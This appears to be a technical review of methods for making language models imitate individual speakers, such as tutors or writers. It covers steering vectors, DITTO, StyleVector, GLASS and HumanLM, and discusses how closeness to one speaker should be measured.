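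*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss that might help. Like SimPO, it averages over tokens. It also samples a different positive steering strength at each training step, so the vector has to work across a range of strengths. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, this loss beat the bidirectional one at introducing a concept into replies. The concepts were topics such as terms related to apple trees, so the experiments don't show whether the loss would also be better at steering toward a person's manner.

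### Two of the example replies

One student had to write the ratio 3 : 2 in the form 1 : n. Tutor 102 asked what 3 must be divided by to get 1, the student answered 1, and the tutor wrote "Almost, try again?" The unsteered model explained that both sides need dividing by 3 and asked for the new ratio. The model steered at half strength replied "Nearly, not 1" and asked again how to get from 3 to 1. It used more words than the tutor, but it also corrected the student and left them to work out the step.

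The other example went badly. A student working out (1 + 3 × 4) / 2 proposed dividing 12 by 2, leaving out the 1. Tutor 2488 gave a long and rather muddled explanation that all of 1 + 12 is divided by 2. The unsteered model said vaguely that the student had to carry out both operations. The steered model accepted the mistake, answering "Yes" with a thumbs-up.

These are single samples at temperature 1, so another draw could have reversed either result. They do show that a reply can become friendlier but no longer teach.

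### Can one direction describe different tutors?

Suppose the pooled model uses an emoji in 20% of turns, a warm tutor in 30% and a brisk tutor in 10%. If the vector raises the model's rate to the warm tutor's 30% at a strength of 1.1, then at the brisk tutor's strength of 0.9 it raises the rate to 28%, when the rate should fall to 10%. The closest the method can come to the brisk tutor's rate is 20%, using a strength near zero.

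A shared vector with similar strengths can help both tutors only where they differ from the pooled model in the same way. Those shared differences are mostly the pooled model's own faults, such as ending a turn too soon. Correcting these faults is useful and could raise the similarity scores, but it makes the model more like a tutor in general rather than more like either one in particular.

The learned strengths are very similar. The $u_i$ have a standard deviation of 0.106, so if they follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 0.90 and 1.11. At a global strength of 0.5, a tutor at 0.9 and a tutor at 1.1 get interventions of 0.45 and 0.55. Moving the global strength from 0.3 to 0.5 changed the win rate by only 0.3 points, so the difference between two typical tutors probably has little effect on what the model writes.

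Short training may explain the narrow spread. Lee and colleagues stopped at step 17 with a learning rate of 0.01. They don't name their optimiser, but Cao and colleagues used AdamW, which moves each parameter by at most about the learning rate per step. If Lee and colleagues did the same, and if each step was a single update as their pseudocode suggests, no $u_i$ could have moved more than about 0.17 from its starting value of zero. The similar strengths would then be weak evidence that the tutors themselves are similar.

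The same arithmetic is more worrying for the vector. Its entries started as random numbers with a standard deviation of 0.5, so changing each by at most 0.17 would leave its direction almost the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.94 or more to the starting vector. Steering with the untrained vector would be an easy control, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

### What a vector at the last layer can learn

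The choice of layer also limits what the vector can express. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activations and converts them into a score for each possible token. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors at single layers to improve mathematical reasoning in several models, including the same Llama model. The last-layer vector worked much like a token substitution. In Llama, it mainly made "Step" more likely as the first word and produced only a modest part of the gain from full training. Sinii and colleagues note that such a vector can't adapt its influence to the position in the reply, so it disturbs later words too.

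A vector of this kind could plausibly learn to favour emojis, "Fab" or a lower chance of stopping. It is poorly suited to encoding a rule such as "give a hint after the first wrong answer and an explanation after the second", because no later layer can combine it with what the student has just said. The unsteered part of the model still processes the conversation, and a push towards certain first words can change the rest of the reply, which may be what happened with "Nearly, not 1".

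Evidence from tutoring also supports this. When Fawzi and colleagues removed their vectors from the early layers of a Qwen model, control got significantly worse for six of the seven tutor moves, while removing them from the late layers did not make it worse for any.

### Reading the order of the tutors

Lee and colleagues conclude from the order of the strengths that the direction runs from building rapport, through diagnosing errors, to completing the task with little teaching. Tutor 283, at the low end, praises students and takes them through a problem step by step. Tutors 102, 1430 and 19, nearer the middle, use short prompts and corrections. Tutor 2488, at the high end, focuses on getting the task finished.

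This reading fits the excerpts but is hard to reconcile with the method. A low strength steers the model in the same direction as a high one, only less far, rather than towards rapport. If that direction led to brisk task completion, turning up the global strength should make replies brisker for every tutor, but Lee and colleagues observed longer replies. So the tutor they describe as giving short answers gets one of the strongest pushes towards length. That tutor's real turn in the fraction example was long, which suggests that "short answers" may not be a reliable description either.

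The excerpts cover five of the 21 tutors and three questions, and Lee and colleagues knew each tutor's place in the order when they interpreted them. Counting emojis, words per turn and questions for all 21 tutors and correlating each count with the strengths would be more convincing. With so few tutors, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.43 in size to be significant at the 5% level. Another useful check would be whether the strengths follow something less interesting, such as how many dialogues each tutor has.

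### Swapping one tutor's strength for another's

A swap test can show whether giving each tutor a separate strength matters. The developer generates replies to Tutor 102's test dialogues with Tutor 102's strength and again with Tutor 2488's, then checks which set is closer to what Tutor 102 wrote. If Tutor 2488's strength does equally well, the gain over the unsteered model comes from the shared vector. Lee and colleagues compare steered replies only with unsteered ones, so their results don't show whether the individual strengths contribute to the gain.

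Because the strengths are so close together, a win rate would be an insensitive test of this. Even with all 2,623 test turns, it can detect a departure from 50% only if the departure is larger than about two points. For a more sensitive test that needs no generated text, the developer can compute the log-probability of each tutor's real utterances under all 21 strengths and count how often the tutor's own strength gives the highest value. The developer can also retrain the vector with every strength fixed at 1. If that model predicts the tutors' utterances equally well, the 21 personal strengths contribute nothing.

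*PRIME* (2025) used an earlier form of the test, giving a personalised model other users' histories and measuring the drop in performance. A more recent example, *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026), computed a separate steering vector for each of 40 simulated users, based on how a model's activations changed after the user asked for revisions. On new topics, the best setting raised the rating of Qwen3-8B's replies by 241 Elo points over no steering, as judged by a language model playing the user. A lead of that size corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

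For five of the users, Wang and colleagues then swapped in vectors from other users. The user's own vector scored 32 to 72 points higher, depending on the settings, which corresponds to winning about 55% to 60% of comparisons. The vectors did contain something personal, but the two results suggest that much of the gain would have come from any user's vector, perhaps because most of the simulated users wanted similar improvements. A swap would probably make even less difference for Lee and colleagues' tutors, because they share one direction, while Wang and colleagues' vectors could point in entirely different directions.

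A swap can also make results look better than they are. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) studied a model that uses a user's past articles to categorize news articles. They replaced the user's history with progressively closer substitutes.

| Replacement for the user's own history | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 |
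| A similar user's history | 3.6 |
| Other users' articles, matched on category and similar in text | 0.9 |

Most of the damage from a random swap came from the change of topic. In a separate experiment, using a user's own history instead of a similar user's improved results by 3.2 points for users whose data had been in training. For new users, the gain was only 0.65 points and could be zero.

Swapping the strengths in Lee and colleagues' model would avoid the topic problem, because the dialogue stays the same and only one number changes. The problem would return if each tutor had a separate vector. One tutor's vector might favour words about fractions and another's words about angles. The right vector would then fit best because it matched the topic rather than the tutor's style. Several tutors in the Eedi data helped with the same questions, so a developer could restrict the swaps to tutors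 who had taught similar material and include some pairs with similar styles.

### The missing comparison with prompting

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they used a single maths dataset, compared their method only with supervised fine-tuning and had no human evaluators. The lack of a prompting baseline matters because prompting takes so little work. A developer could put a few of Tutor 102's past turns in the prompt, or a sentence saying that this tutor corrects briefly and lets the student retry.

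Turner and Kurzeja (2025) ran into this risk with vectors trained using a bidirectional preference method. On early versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 models, the vectors raised scores on a truthfulness test by more than 10%. On the next version, prompting had become much stronger, the vectors no longer beat it, and the researchers ended the project.

### Several directions

Lee and colleagues propose learning several directions in future work. One way to do it would be to separate what the tutors share from how they differ:

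$$\text{activations} \;\leftarrow\; \text{activations} + \alpha\Big(v_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} c_{ik}\, v_k\Big), \qquad \sum_{i} c_{ik} = 0.$$

The vector $v_0$ would capture what most tutors do that the pooled model doesn't. The coefficients $c_{ik}$ could be negative and would sum to zero across tutors, so each $v_k$ could only describe differences between tutors. Even with $K = 1$, a warm tutor and a brisk one could be steered in opposite directions. With $K = 2$, warmth and giving answers away could vary separately, so a tutor could do both.

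Comparing such a model on held-out dialogues with one that has only $v_0$ would measure how much of the improvement is specific to individual tutors. Adding directions until the predictions stop improving would show how many separate habits the data can support. That number may be small because some tutors have so few dialogues.

Learned directions may also overlap. Cao and colleagues found that their power-seeking and wealth-seeking vectors strengthened each other's behaviour. With both vectors applied, the model's power-seeking score was 2.67, compared with 2.38 for the power vector alone, and its wealth-seeking score was 2.30, compared with 1.89 for the wealth vector alone. A direction for warmth could similarly change how often the model gives away the answer, so a developer adjusting either behaviour would need to measure both.

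## A separate model or vector for each speaker

Separate weights or a separate vector for each tutor can represent tutors who differ from the average in opposite ways, which Lee and colleagues' shared vector can't do. But each tutor's weights or vector must then be derived from that tutor's utterances alone, and some tutors have few.

### Training a model on a few texts

Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024) developed Demonstration ITerated Task Optimization (DITTO) for people who will supply fewer than ten examples of their writing. The method, which they describe in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, turns these examples, or demonstrations, into a much larger set of preference pairs:

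1. Fine-tune the model briefly on the demonstrations. This SFT model is the starting point and stays the reference model for DPO throughout.
2. Have the current model write several replies to each demonstration's prompt.
3. Rank all the texts by source, with the demonstrations first, then the newest replies, then the older ones.
4. Train the model with DPO on pairs from this ranking, and return to step 2.

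In each batch, 70% of the pairs rank a demonstration above a reply from the current model, 20% rank a demonstration above a reply from an earlier version, and 10% rank a newer reply above an older one. These are all source labels, but the last 10% also depend on the assumption that the model improves from round to round. Shaikh and colleagues found that it usually does, but they can't guarantee it. They include the last 10% because the other pairs lower the probability of everything except the demonstrations, which encourages the model to memorise them.

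With seven demonstrations and ten replies to each prompt, every round adds 70 demonstration-reply pairs. The preferred responses are always the same seven demonstrations, so the new pairs add information about how the model writes but not about how the person does.

Shaikh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the trained model can earn a higher reward than the demonstrations. That would be welcome in a tool for writing better emails, but it is a problem for imitation, because text that scores as more typical of the author than the author's own writing exaggerates the author's style.

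### Twenty authors and sixteen users

The main test used ten authors who wrote emails and blog posts and ten who wrote news articles, with seven training texts per author. DITTO, SFT and SPIN all started from the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral chat model. GPT-4 compared two generated texts with a real text by the author and chose the generated text that sounded more like the author.

| Win rate | Emails and blog posts | News articles |
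|---|---|---|
| DITTO | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 56.8% | 73.9% |
| SPIN | 51.6% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4 with the seven texts in its prompt | 63.9% | 53.7% |
| Mistral with the seven texts in its prompt | 46.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 31.9% | 19.4% |
| Mistral without examples | 27.3% | 18.1% |

DITTO's win rate averaged 77.1% across six opponents, two of which were given none of the author's writing, so this is not its win rate against SFT alone. On emails and blog posts, its lead over GPT-4 with examples was not statistically significant. LLM judges sometimes favour their own prose, and if this one did, that would have lowered DITTO's win rate in those comparisons.

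In a second test, 16 people, many of them PhD students, each wrote four emails as demonstrations. They then compared emails for two new tasks without knowing which method had produced each one. DITTO won 68.8% of its comparisons, SFT 55.5% and GPT-4 with the demonstrations 51.6%. GPT-4 with instructions the participants had written and refined themselves won 46.9%. The participants chose the email they preferred, which may not have been the one most like their own writing. They could start their demonstrations from GPT-4 drafts, and often changed nearly half of the text.

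One of the researchers also chose the better reply in each of 500 pairs of model-written replies. DPO on those pairs did not match DITTO trained on four of the same researcher's demonstrations, even when the replies came from a model already fine-tuned on those demonstrations. When neither reply resembles what the person would write, choosing the better one reveals little about the person's style. But the result comes from only this one researcher.

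### Fresh replies and a fixed reference

Shaikh and colleagues removed parts of DITTO to see which ones mattered, using the emails and blog posts.

| Version | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Full DITTO | 70.1% |
| No pairs of newer and older replies | 68.1% |
| No pairs of demonstrations and older replies | 63.6% |
| All dispreferred replies sampled once, at the start | 57.3% |
| Reference model updated every round | 45.8% |

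The drop to 57.3% fits the earlier calculation that fresh replies restrain exaggeration. The drop to 45.8% suggests avoiding SPIN's updated reference with so little data. A fixed reference keeps penalising distance from the SFT model, but updating it resets the penalty to zero each round, so the model can drift further. Shaikh and colleagues suspect overfitting. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) also keeps the reference fixed and uses DITTO only for its small-data comparison.

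Performance improved quickly over the first three demonstrations and more slowly after that. Training on seven demonstrations took 15 minutes, compared with two minutes for SFT. The trained models lost other skills, and some answered programming requests with "I have no idea how to write code." Switching off the author's LoRA adapter for such requests solved this.

None of these texts are dialogue. An email contains several sentences written in response to one prompt, whereas seven tutor turns might total a hundred words. Seven lessons would be a fairer equivalent, or about 80 tutor turns in Lee and colleagues' data. Even so, if a student's first wrong answer comes up once per lesson, the model has only seven examples of how the tutor reacts to it. Tests on emails and articles also can't show whether DITTO would learn to adapt to what a student has just said.

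### StyleVector: subtracting a generic reply

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, represent each person by a vector and train nothing. Their method, StyleVector, takes each input $x_i$ that a user has responded to, such as an article in need of a headline, and has a general model write its own response $\hat{y}_i$. The steered model then reads the input once with the user's text $y_i$ and once with the generic one. The vector is the average difference in activations at the last token:

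$$v_u = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i)\big],$$

where $h$ stands for the activations at a chosen layer and $n$ for the number of texts. When the model writes for that user, it adds a multiple of $v_u$ at every new token. Layers from about the middle of the network onwards worked best.

The general model was GPT-3.5, and the steered model was Llama 2 chat with 7 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter for each user, once with SFT and once with DPO on the same pairs of user and generic text. The scores are ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure that Lee and colleagues used.

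| Task | Llama 2 | SFT | DPO | StyleVector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 0.2056 | 0.2038 | 0.2020 | 0.2060 |
| Reddit posts | 0.1299 | 0.1303 | 0.1277 | 0.1361 |
| Product reviews | 0.1380 | 0.1364 | 0.1320 | 0.1448 |
| News headlines | 0.0398 | 0.0407 | 0.0401 | 0.0411 |
| Paper titles | 0.1086 | 0.1100 | 0.1047 | 0.1366 |
| Tweets | 0.2506 | 0.2341 | 0.2204 | 0.2827 |

StyleVector scored highest on every task, although its gain on abstracts was negligible. Preparing a user's vector for the abstracts task also took less time than SFT (27 seconds compared with 132), and a vector takes up less storage than an adapter (0.01 MB compared with 17 MB).

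StyleVector's largest gain, on paper titles, nearly disappeared when Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison in *From Profiles to Steering Vectors*, using Llama 3 8B and five texts per user. On titles, StyleVector scored 0.394, compared with 0.388 for the unsteered model and 0.408 for SFT, though it beat SFT on the other three tasks. Unsteered Llama 3 scored more than three times as high on titles as unsteered Llama 2. Llama 2 may have surrounded its titles with unwanted explanation, in which case the vector helped mainly by removing that explanation.

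### Why DPO scored below SFT

DPO scored below SFT on all six tasks and below the unmodified model on five. Some of the differences are tiny, but DPO is unlikely to have scored below SFT on all six tasks by chance. The way Zhang and colleagues set up DPO suggests several explanations.

GPT-3.5 wrote the dispreferred texts, but the reference model was Llama 2. At the optimum of the DPO loss, a mismatch like this can move a model away from the person it should imitate, as the earlier example of a tutor's emojis showed. Some of the training also goes into making GPT-3.5's wording less likely, though Llama 2 might never have used it.

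The reference model was also the original chat model, not one fine-tuned on the user's texts, so those texts probably had a low probability at the start of training, like the human-written refusals that Li and colleagues abandoned. DPO could then have lowered its loss mainly by making the generic texts less likely.

ROUGE-L may understate what a model learns from DPO. Suppose a user's headline and the generic one both contain "teen", "safe" and "online". SFT makes these words more likely. DPO raises their probability in the user's headline and lowers it in the generic one, so the two effects largely cancel and the model mostly learns how the headlines differ. ROUGE-L still counts the shared words, which DPO does little to make more likely.

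DITTO differs on all these points. It starts with SFT and takes its dispreferred texts from the model it is training, and its judge compared style. The six results are therefore evidence against using another model's replies with an untuned reference, not against DPO for individual speakers in general. SFT also beat the unmodified model on only three of the six tasks, so these users' texts were hard to learn from with either loss.

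### Does the subtraction leave only style?

StyleVector assumes that the user's text contains content and style, that the generic text contains the same content without the style, and that subtraction therefore leaves the style. If activations were simply a sum of such parts, each difference would be

$$h(x_i, y_i) - h(x_i, \hat{y}_i) \approx (c_i - \hat{c}_i) + (s_u - s_g),$$

where $c_i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ are the contents of the two texts, $s_u$ is the user's style and $s_g$ is the general model's style.

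The content cancels only if both texts have the same content, and responses to the same input rarely do. In the tutoring pair about the triangle, the tutor gave two widths and asked for a third, while the model wrote "Great!" Averaging over many texts removes content differences that vary at random, but not those that recur. One of Zhang and colleagues' users wrote headlines about keeping children safe, such as "Parent Alert: Tips for Keeping Your Children Safe this Summer". The tokens closest to this user's vector were a colon, "ips" (from "Tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". The colon is clearly style, but "Tips for" may only reflect that this person writes advice for parents.

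The general model's style doesn't cancel either, so every user's vector contains it with a minus sign. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate users' texts from GPT-3.5's at every layer, and they take this as evidence that the activations encode personal style. But the classifier only had to distinguish users from GPT-3.5, not from each other.

Subtracting the average vector matters most for speakers who differ in opposite ways. For example, if the general model scores 10 on a warmth scale, a warm tutor 6 and a brisk tutor 2, the tutors' vectors are −4 and −8, and both make the model brisker. Subtracting their average, −6, leaves +2 and −2, so one vector makes a model warmer and the other makes it brisker. The original vectors are suited to steering the general model, at 10, and the centred ones to steering a pooled model, at 4.

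Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction may not fully separate style from content and that one vector may mix several aspects of style. *Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (2026) makes the same criticism of steering directions taken from natural text. *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation* (2026) applies subtraction to weights instead. It trains a content adapter on plain statements of what an author's passages are about, then excludes from the author's style adapter the directions that the content adapter uses.

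### Selecting the words that are personal

Not every word in a user's history is characteristic of the user. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, therefore score each token by how much more likely it becomes when a model has also read the user's other texts:

$$\Delta_t = \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{other texts, task}) - \log p(\text{token} \mid \text{task}).$$

Suppose a model gives "Fab" a probability of 0.2% at the start of a tutor's turn, and 20% after reading the tutor's other lessons. "Fab" then scores $\log 100$, or 4.6. If "triangle" already has a probability of 30% because the question mentions a triangle, and the lessons raise it to 33%, it scores about 0.1. Zhao and colleagues kept tokens that scored at least 0.7 or 1.0, depending on the task, so a token had to become at least twice as likely. A language model then turned these tokens into a fluent description of the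 user's style, and the steering vector combined this description with the user's original texts.

With an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, adding SteerX to StyleVector raised its METEOR score, a measure of word overlap, from 0.210 to 0.214 on film and television reviews and from 0.190 to 0.194 on Reddit posts. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the score fell from 0.220 to 0.219 on the reviews and stayed at 0.215 on the Reddit posts. The gains were mostly larger when Zhao and colleagues applied SteerX to a different method, which amplifies the effect of a user's history on the scores of possible next tokens. The largest gain was from 0.224 to 0.233.

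The score discounts content that comes from the task but keeps content that comes from the user. If a reviewer mentions the soundtrack in every review, "soundtrack" will be among the selected tokens. SteerX therefore isolates what is personal to the user, which includes topics as well as style. This may be useful for a writing assistant, since what people choose to mention is part of their preferences.

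### Sparse features and separate situations

In GLASS, Chen, Zhang and colleagues try to separate style from content with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Single features tend to have clearer meanings than single activations. GLASS averages the features over all the tokens a user has written and converts the average back into a vector. When generating paper titles, this gave a ROUGE-L of 0.406, compared with 0.383 for averaging the raw activations, which scored lower than the unsteered model.

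GLASS adds a second vector that depends on the situation. It groups the user's past prompts by their words and computes a vector for each group. Each vector contrasts the user's real text, which the model reads after examples of the user's writing, with a reply that the model wrote after seeing examples by other people. A new prompt gets the vector of the nearest group.

GLASS scored highest on 11 of 12 measures across four tasks. Its ROUGE-L on headlines was 0.164, compared with 0.152 for StyleVector and 0.143 for SFT. Changing the topics or lengths of the texts in users' histories also reduced its performance less than that of methods using ordinary activations, which is more direct evidence of better separation.

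Two other results suggest that the vectors capture only a little of each person. GPT-5 rated how well the outputs matched the user from 1 to 5, and GLASS averaged between 1.99 and 2.16, against about 1.1 for the unsteered model. GLASS also scored 0.158 on headlines with a single past text per user, so more than 80% of its gain over the unsteered model's 0.131 came from the first text. One headline can show a model what headlines in the collection look like without revealing much about its author.

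Grouping tutoring prompts by their words would probably produce one group for fractions and another for angles. Groups for greetings, first mistakes and repeated mistakes would be more useful, because that is where tutors' methods differ.

### Splitting style into aspects

In *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026) control for content more directly. Their method rewrites a given text in the style of an example. A model paraphrases the example with one aspect of its style reversed, such as making a figurative passage literal. The example and its paraphrase have nearly the same content, so subtracting the paraphrase's activations from the example's gives a direction for that aspect. The main experiments combine four aspects: figurative language, tone, perspective and structure.

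The paraphrases isolated vocabulary and tone much better than structure. GPT-4.1 judged that the intended aspect had changed most in 98.5% of the vocabulary rewrites and 93.5% of the tone rewrites, but in only 25.5% of the structure rewrites. Changing how an argument unfolds usually changes its sentences and words too. A tutor's habit of asking before explaining would be hard to isolate for the same reason.

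The aspect directions all shared a large component. After Tran and colleagues removed it, 60% of the pairs of remainders pointed partly against each other. Some of this is automatic, because removing the shared component from a few vectors leaves remainders that sum to roughly zero, so they can't all point the same way. A steering test gives better evidence that the remainders matter. Steering with the shared component alone scored 0.267 on a measure of style similarity. Adding the remainders raised the score to 0.339, and adding them with the opposite sign lowered it to 0.153.

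Simple averaging cancels some of these remainders, so Tran and colleagues give more weight to large entries and to directions that agree with the others. The table compares the result on the same measure with a single direction computed as in StyleVector.

| Texts | Llama 3.2 3B, single direction | Llama, combined aspects | Qwen3 4B, single direction | Qwen, combined aspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
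| Short Reddit posts | 0.552 | 0.676 | 0.655 | 0.678 |
| Tweets | 0.567 | 0.763 | 0.737 | 0.756 |
| Long Reddit posts | 0.621 | 0.640 | 0.701 | 0.715 |

Combining aspects helped in every case, but with Qwen the improvement was small. On tweets, Llama gained a lot in style, but similarity of meaning fell from 0.704 to 0.551. Human annotators preferred the Qwen version to TinyStyler, a model trained for style transfer, in 61.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties.

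In every contrast, a person wrote the example and a model wrote the paraphrase. The shared part, which Tran and colleagues call an authorship backbone, may therefore partly reflect the difference between human and machine prose, and they concede that it could reflect the model that wrote the paraphrases. Comparing the backbones of different authors would help settle this, because nearly identical backbones would contain little about any one author.

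Splitting style into parts also works only if each part can be steered. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) tested vectors for 36 traits on two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one Qwen and one Llama. Formal tone, informal tone and rhetorical questions were among the easiest traits to produce in both models. The emoji vector worked very well in Qwen but not in Llama. Many vectors had less effect on summaries and emails than on the general questions used to find them, and combining more vectors made each trait fainter. A vector found from a tutor's explanations may likewise work poorly in greetings.

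### Choosing how to store a speaker

| | Separate weights | Separate vector | Shared vector with one strength per speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text per speaker in the experiments | 7 texts for DITTO | 5 texts for GLASS, averages of 18 to 287 for StyleVector | Average of 74 lessons for the pooled model |
| Storage per speaker | 17 to 18 MB | About 0.01 MB | One number, plus one vector for everyone |
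| Speakers who differ in opposite ways | Yes | Yes | No |
| Different behaviour in different situations | The adapter can learn it | Only indirectly, unless the developer switches vectors | Only indirectly |

Storage matters for a service with a million users, where adapters would take up about 17 terabytes and vectors about 10 gigabytes. For 21 tutors, the adapters would take up less than 400 megabytes, so a developer can choose whichever method imitates the tutors best.

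The amount of text is a tighter limit. A 17 MB adapter contains about four million numbers if each takes four bytes, while a vector for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model contains 4,096. The adapter can therefore learn when a tutor hints and when they explain, but it can also memorise seven texts. The vector is too small to memorise them, though it may still pick up their topics.

An adapter can take the machine's text as input instead of treating it as a dispreferred reply. *Small Is Enough* (2026) trains an adapter for each user to turn machine-edited text back into the user's own style. The user's version is the target, so SFT is sufficient, and the two texts have much the same content. With tutors, a developer could have the pooled model draft each reply and an adapter rewrite it. This would suit differences in wording, but if a draft gave away the answer, a rewriter that preserves content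 would give it away too.

A tutor with few lessons can borrow from the others without having to share their direction. Let $\bar{d}_i$ be the average difference in activations between tutor $i$'s utterances and the pooled model's replies, $n_i$ the number of utterances, and $\bar{d}$ the average of $\bar{d}_i$ over all the tutors. A standard statistical compromise is

$$v_i = \frac{n_i}{n_i + k}\,\bar{d}_i + \frac{k}{n_i + k}\,\bar{d},$$

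where a larger $k$ means more borrowing. With $k$ at 100, a tutor with 74 lessons, or about 870 turns, would have a vector that is 90% their own. For a tutor with five lessons, or about 59 turns, the share would be 37%, and it would rise as the tutor taught more. The developer can choose $k$ by checking which value best predicts utterances from lessons that played no part in computing the vectors.

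## Measuring how close a model comes to one speaker

Most experiments with individual speakers scored generated replies by word overlap, an LLM judge's choice or a person's preference. A reply can score well on any of these because it sounds like this person rather than another, but also for two reasons that aren't about the speaker: it sounds human, or it suits the conversation.

Suppose a tutor who likes short questions and the word "Fab" is helping with the rectangle and triangle problem and writes, "Fab. How wide is the triangle?" Each of these invented replies falls short in a different way.

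| Reply | Sounds human | Suits the context | Sounds like this tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Excellent progress! Let us now determine the width of the triangular section." | No | Yes | No |
| "Right, what's the width of the triangle then?" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Fab. What do you get for 3 × 5 + 4?" | Yes | No | Yes |

The last reply could even be one of the tutor's real utterances, copied from a lesson on equations.

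### Word overlap, embeddings, win rates and attribution

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the generated and the recorded reply, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has $L$ words and the replies have $a$ and $b$ words, the score is usually $2L/(a+b)$. BLEU measures the share of the generated reply's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also occur in the recorded reply. It combines the four shares into a geometric mean and lowers the score if the generated reply is shorter than the recorded one.

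"Great. How wide is the triangle?" lacks the tutor's favourite word, but it scores 0.83 on ROUGE-L and 0.76 on BLEU because it shares five of its six words with the tutor's reply. "Fab! And the triangle, what's its width?" includes the favourite word but scores only 0.46 on ROUGE-L. It scores zero on BLEU because it shares no run of three words with the tutor's reply.

Embedding similarity is the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the meanings of the two texts. A paraphrase can score well even if it shares few words with the original, so the measure is a weak test of style. "Excellent progress! Let us now determine the width of the triangular section" would probably score well because it makes the same request as the original.

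When a judge picks which of two generated replies is closer to a real utterance, a model's win rate depends on its opponent. "Right, what's the width of the triangle then?" would easily beat "Great!", but it would also win if almost any other tutor had been teaching, so the win is weak evidence that the model is close to this particular tutor.

Authorship attribution identifies which of several known people wrote a text, usually with a classifier trained on their earlier writing. Unlike the other three measures, it compares the speaker with other speakers, but it can give high scores to caricature. Suppose this tutor says "Fab" in 10% of turns and no colleague ever does. If a model started every turn with "Fab", the classifier would attribute all of them to the tutor, even though 90% of the tutor's real turns lack the word and are harder to attribute. The target should therefore be the rate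 at which the classifier recognises the tutor's own unseen turns. A much higher rate suggests that the model is exaggerating, which DPO with a low beta can cause.

### Why one recorded turn is a poor target

A recorded turn is only one of the replies the tutor might have given. In a given context, the tutor might write "Yes." 40% of the time and each of three other replies 20% of the time. A perfect copy of the tutor would then match the recorded reply with probability $0.4^2 + 3 \times 0.2^2 = 0.28$, while a model that always writes "Yes." would match it with probability $0.4$.

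Any score that compares one generated reply with one recorded reply favours a model that always gives the reply with the highest expected score over a perfect copy of the tutor. The perfect copy's expected score is an average over everything the tutor might say, and an average can't exceed the score of the best single reply.

Log-probability avoids this problem. Averaged over many turns, it is highest for the model whose probabilities match the tutor's. A model that only ever writes "Yes." scores negative infinity as soon as the tutor writes anything else. But computing log-probability requires access to the model's probabilities, and nobody knows what value a perfect copy of the tutor would reach.

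To find out how well a perfect copy of the tutor would score on measures that compare texts, the developer can ask the tutor to answer some of the same contexts again a few weeks later. If the tutor's second replies score 0.3 on ROUGE-L against the first, a model that scores 0.28 is doing well.

### HumanLM

*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) responds to this problem by changing what the model has to match. A person who disagrees with a plan might call it "a bad idea" one day and make a sarcastic remark the next. The paper argues that a model trained to imitate the wording can pick up the person's emojis and still get the disagreement wrong.

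The HumanLM model learns to describe the state behind a response along six dimensions: belief, goal, value, stance, emotion and communication. Communication means how the person structures a response, such as asking or asserting, rather than their choice of words. An LLM judge compares several candidate descriptions with the recorded response, and reinforcement learning rewards the more accurate ones. Training also rewards the complete responses that the model writes after reasoning about these states.

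For testing, Wu and colleagues assembled about 216,000 responses by 26,000 people:

- YouTube comments on BBC and CNN videos
- Amazon book reviews
- Reddit replies about personal disputes
- responses to political blog posts on Medium
- users' turns in chatbot conversations
- emails from the Enron collection

In every set except the chatbot one, the model received a profile of the person, summarised from up to 20 early responses. The judge came from a different company than the one used in training. It picked out one to three key points in the real response, checked how well the generated response covered them, and deducted marks for unsupported additions. All the models in the table started from Qwen3 8B.

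| Method | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| HumanLM | 13.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole responses, with reasoning | 10.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on whole responses, without reasoning | 10.3 |
| No training, without reasoning | 9.5 |
| SFT with synthetic reasoning | 8.6 |
| No training, with reasoning | 8.4 |
| SFT | 6.5 |

HumanLM beat the best alternative on each dataset by an average of 16.3%, but every score is low. SFT came last, although Wu and colleagues noticed that it copied people's tone well. Its responses were often too long and took the opposite view. A judge that counts key points gives little credit for tone, so this result mostly reflects what people would say rather than how they would say it. Compared with the untrained reasoning model, HumanLM raised the stance score on the Reddit data from 42.7 to 49.9, but the communication score only from 18.7 to 20.4.

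In a separate study, 111 people wrote their own reply to a Reddit post and then rated three simulated replies for similarity to it. HumanLM had the highest win rate at 41.4%, compared with 30.6% for the untrained reasoning model and 27.9% for the one trained on whole responses. Its replies averaged 6.5 out of 10 for similarity. The share of participants who found its reply mostly similar or nearly identical to their own is 55.9% in the paper's introduction but 68.6% in its results.

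The people being simulated are the best judges of these replies. However, the SFT model was not among the three, so the study can't support the paper's claim that matching states works better than imitating responses. The participants also didn't see any replies written for someone else. Two strangers who both side with the poster may write similar replies, so some of the similarity may not be specific to the individual.

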